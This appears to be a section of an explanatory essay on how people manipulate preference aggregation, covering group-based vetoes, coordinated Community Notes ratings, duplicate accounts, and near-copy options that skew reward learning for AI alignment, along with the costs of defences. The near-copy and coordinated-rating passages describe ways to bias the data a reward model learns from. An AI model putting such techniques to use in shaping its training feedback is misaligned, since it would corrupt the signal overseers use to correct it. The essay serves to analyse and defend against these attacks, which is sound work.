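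A more serious problem when looking for conflict is that the limit on lost reward depends on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators. Suppose 70 annotators give caution a weight of 0 and 30 give it a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.5, but the median is 0, so the policy would ignore caution even though it matters a great deal to 30% of annotators.

Developers could accept some manipulation and limit how much a group gains from it. The proportional method from Kim and colleagues caps a group's probability of getting its favourite option at γ₁w + γ₂, however its members misreport, where w is the group's share of the population and γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. If γ₁ were 0.5, a group making up 20% of the population could get its favourite with a probability of at most 60%. An individual may still gain by misreporting.

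### Changing the groups to change the result

Rules that depend on groups give people another reason to misreport, because their answers determine which group the algorithm puts them in. Suppose a company adopts a rule only if at least 60% of every group supports it. It consults 1,000 people. Of these, 100 coordinate to oppose the rule, and 80% of the other 900 support it.

| Where the 100 opponents are | Support in each group | Result |
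|---|---|---|
| Inside one of two groups of 500 | 64%, 80% | The company adopts the rule |
| In a group of their own | 80%, 80%, 0% | The company rejects the rule |

In a group of 500, the 320 supporters outvote the opponents. If the same 100 people are counted as a separate group, they can veto the rule, even though nobody has changed their vote on it. Polis's group-aware consensus has no fixed cut-off, but the split has much the same effect there, lowering the rule's score from 0.51 to about 0.006.

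To form a separate group, the opponents would have to give similar answers to other statements, including ones they don't care about. The algorithm might then report a group with a distinctive outlook, even though its members actually agree on only one thing.

People can also fake agreement between groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets users write short notes about misleading posts. It shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and it infers who usually disagrees from their past ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated coordinated accounts whose rating histories made them look like people with different views. These accounts could have pushed up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median over the threshold for being shown, with fewer than ten extra ratings.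 The simulation used historical data and tested only the core algorithm, without the platform's other safeguards or the ratings that a newly visible note would attract.

### Duplicate people, options and statements

One person with several accounts can manipulate even a rule that is strategyproof for individuals. In the example with five users, suppose one of those at 8 opens two more accounts and reports 8 from each. The answers are now 2, 3, 4, 8, 8, 8 and 8, so the median rises from 4 to 8 even though no account exaggerates. Polis doesn't reliably prevent this, because it recognises participants by a browser cookie, and someone who clears the cookie can count as a new person.

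Duplicate options can change a result even when every person is real and every answer honest. Suppose 60% of users rank strict filtering first, moderate second and none last. Another 15% prefer moderate, then none, then strict, and the remaining 25% prefer none, then moderate, then strict. Someone adds a near-copy of the version with no filter:

| Option | Win rate with three options | Win rate after adding the copy | Win rate if the copy and original count half each |
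|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate filtering | 57.5% | 63.3% | 57.5% |

With the copy added, moderate filtering wins because it beats the unfiltered version more often than strict filtering does, and that comparison now counts twice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward learning is vulnerable to such near-copies. Their remedy gives less weight to outputs that resemble others, much as the last column does. In a test where language models wrote and judged answers to one prompt, adding near-copies affected the ordinary reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

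This remedy requires a good measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues assume that people value similar outputs similarly and suggest comparing the outputs' embeddings. But opposing demands can have similar embeddings if their wording is similar, so a developer who relied on embeddings could mistake two such demands for copies and give them less weight.

Flooding a consultation with similar statements can change the groups, as the earlier paraphrases of one statement did. It also draws people's attention away from the other statements. If each participant votes on 30 of 100 statements chosen at random, about 30% of participants vote on any given statement. Adding 50 near-copies cuts this to 20%. The effect could be larger on Polis, which gives new statements extra priority.

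Polis also automatically records an "agree" vote from whoever submits a statement. Gelauff used submitters' other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements he could assess. These predictions are rough, and people may submit a view just to see how others respond. Still, analysts can easily remove the automatic votes before grouping participants.

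### Evidence from real platforms

Documented cases of people manipulating an opinion map are hard to find. Gelauff removed two of the 271 Polis conversations he collected because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, but he doesn't say what happened in them. Manipulation could have gone unnoticed in the other conversations, because successful manipulation may leave no obvious trace.

Researchers have studied Community Notes more closely, though mostly through simulation. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite reports of politically motivated ratings on the real platform. They ran Community Notes' published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful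 notes, even though these raters didn't coordinate.

The algorithm includes a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the consensus. The filter worked when few raters were dishonest, but when about 12% were, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer caught them. Even with no dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in the larger simulations, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others.

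### What the defences cost

**Identity checks** stop one person from voting many times. If the 100 opponents in the veto example were ten people with ten accounts each, checks would reduce them to about 1% of participants. Checks would not stop 100 real people from coordinating. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and Selvam and colleagues note that stricter checks would shut out legitimate contributors. With such checks, a benefits agency could lose the claimants who matter most to its consultation, such as people without a stable address or those who fear that criticism could affect their claim.

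**Random sampling** makes it harder for organised groups to take over. Suppose 100,000 people have a stake in a system and 100 of them coordinate. If they all join an open consultation with 1,000 participants, they make up 10% of it, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only one of them on average. X now compares each Community Note's score from all ratings with its score from ratings it requested from a random sample of contributors. If the scores differ too much, it doesn't show the note as helpful. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, calculate that sampling 1% of contributors would make manipulation about a hundred times as expensive.

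Sampling also leaves fewer members of real minorities to analyze. A group that makes up 1% of stakeholders would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, which may be too few for an algorithm to separate from everyone else. Developers can invite extra members of a small group, but only if they already know it exists. The people selected can also still exaggerate.

**Medians** limit the effect of exaggerated answers but not of duplicate accounts. The company in the veto example could use the median of the groups' support, which is 80% whether or not the opponents' group is genuine. This would remove the false veto, but it would also let the company adopt a rule that every member of a real minority rejects.

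**Minimum group sizes** have a similar drawback. If a group needs 15% of participants to block a rule, the 100 opponents can't veto it, but neither can 100 claimants who would lose their income under it. The dishonest group may get around the limit more easily, since it can recruit people or open accounts until it reaches 150. Community Notes has a related safeguard that requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but according to Selvam and colleagues, it adds little protection against accounts that already appear on both sides.

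**Withholding the rule** makes manipulation harder to plan. But people can often guess that an extreme answer will help them, and secrecy prevents the losing side from checking whether the company followed its own procedure. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. This would help an attacker, but it also let researchers find the weakness and propose a defence. A company could instead publish the rule in advance and keep secret only which participants it will sample for checking. If the rule is strategyproof, the company doesn't need to keep it secret.

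### Why an honest bloc can look like a dishonest one

Suppose 100 benefit claimants meet to discuss a proposal for faster automated decisions, and all vote against it because they fear wrongful refusals. In another town, a rival software company persuades 100 people with no stake in the matter to cast the same votes. No algorithm that receives only the votes can identify the honest group.

The same is true of comparisons. In the model used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a strategic annotator answers exactly as an honest person with different weights would. Asking each question twice won't expose the deception, because someone following a plan gives the same answer both times. Their disagreement then looks more persistent than that of an honest person who sometimes changes their answer.

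Other records can help, but they are ambiguous too. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. In a consultation, a charity that emails a link to its members could produce a burst of similar but sincere votes within an hour. Filtering out people who disagree with the consensus is even riskier, because a real minority disagrees with it by definition.

Deleting a real objection is a worse error than investigating a false one, because the company loses only some time on a false objection but may build a system that harms people without ever measuring their regret if it deletes a real one. So a small group's opposition is a good reason to investigate, even if the company doesn't give the group an automatic veto. Investigators can ask members what they would lose and look for evidence that doesn't depend on votes. For example, the benefits agency could have staff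 recheck a random sample of the software's refusals, since coordinated voting wouldn't affect how many turned out to be wrong.
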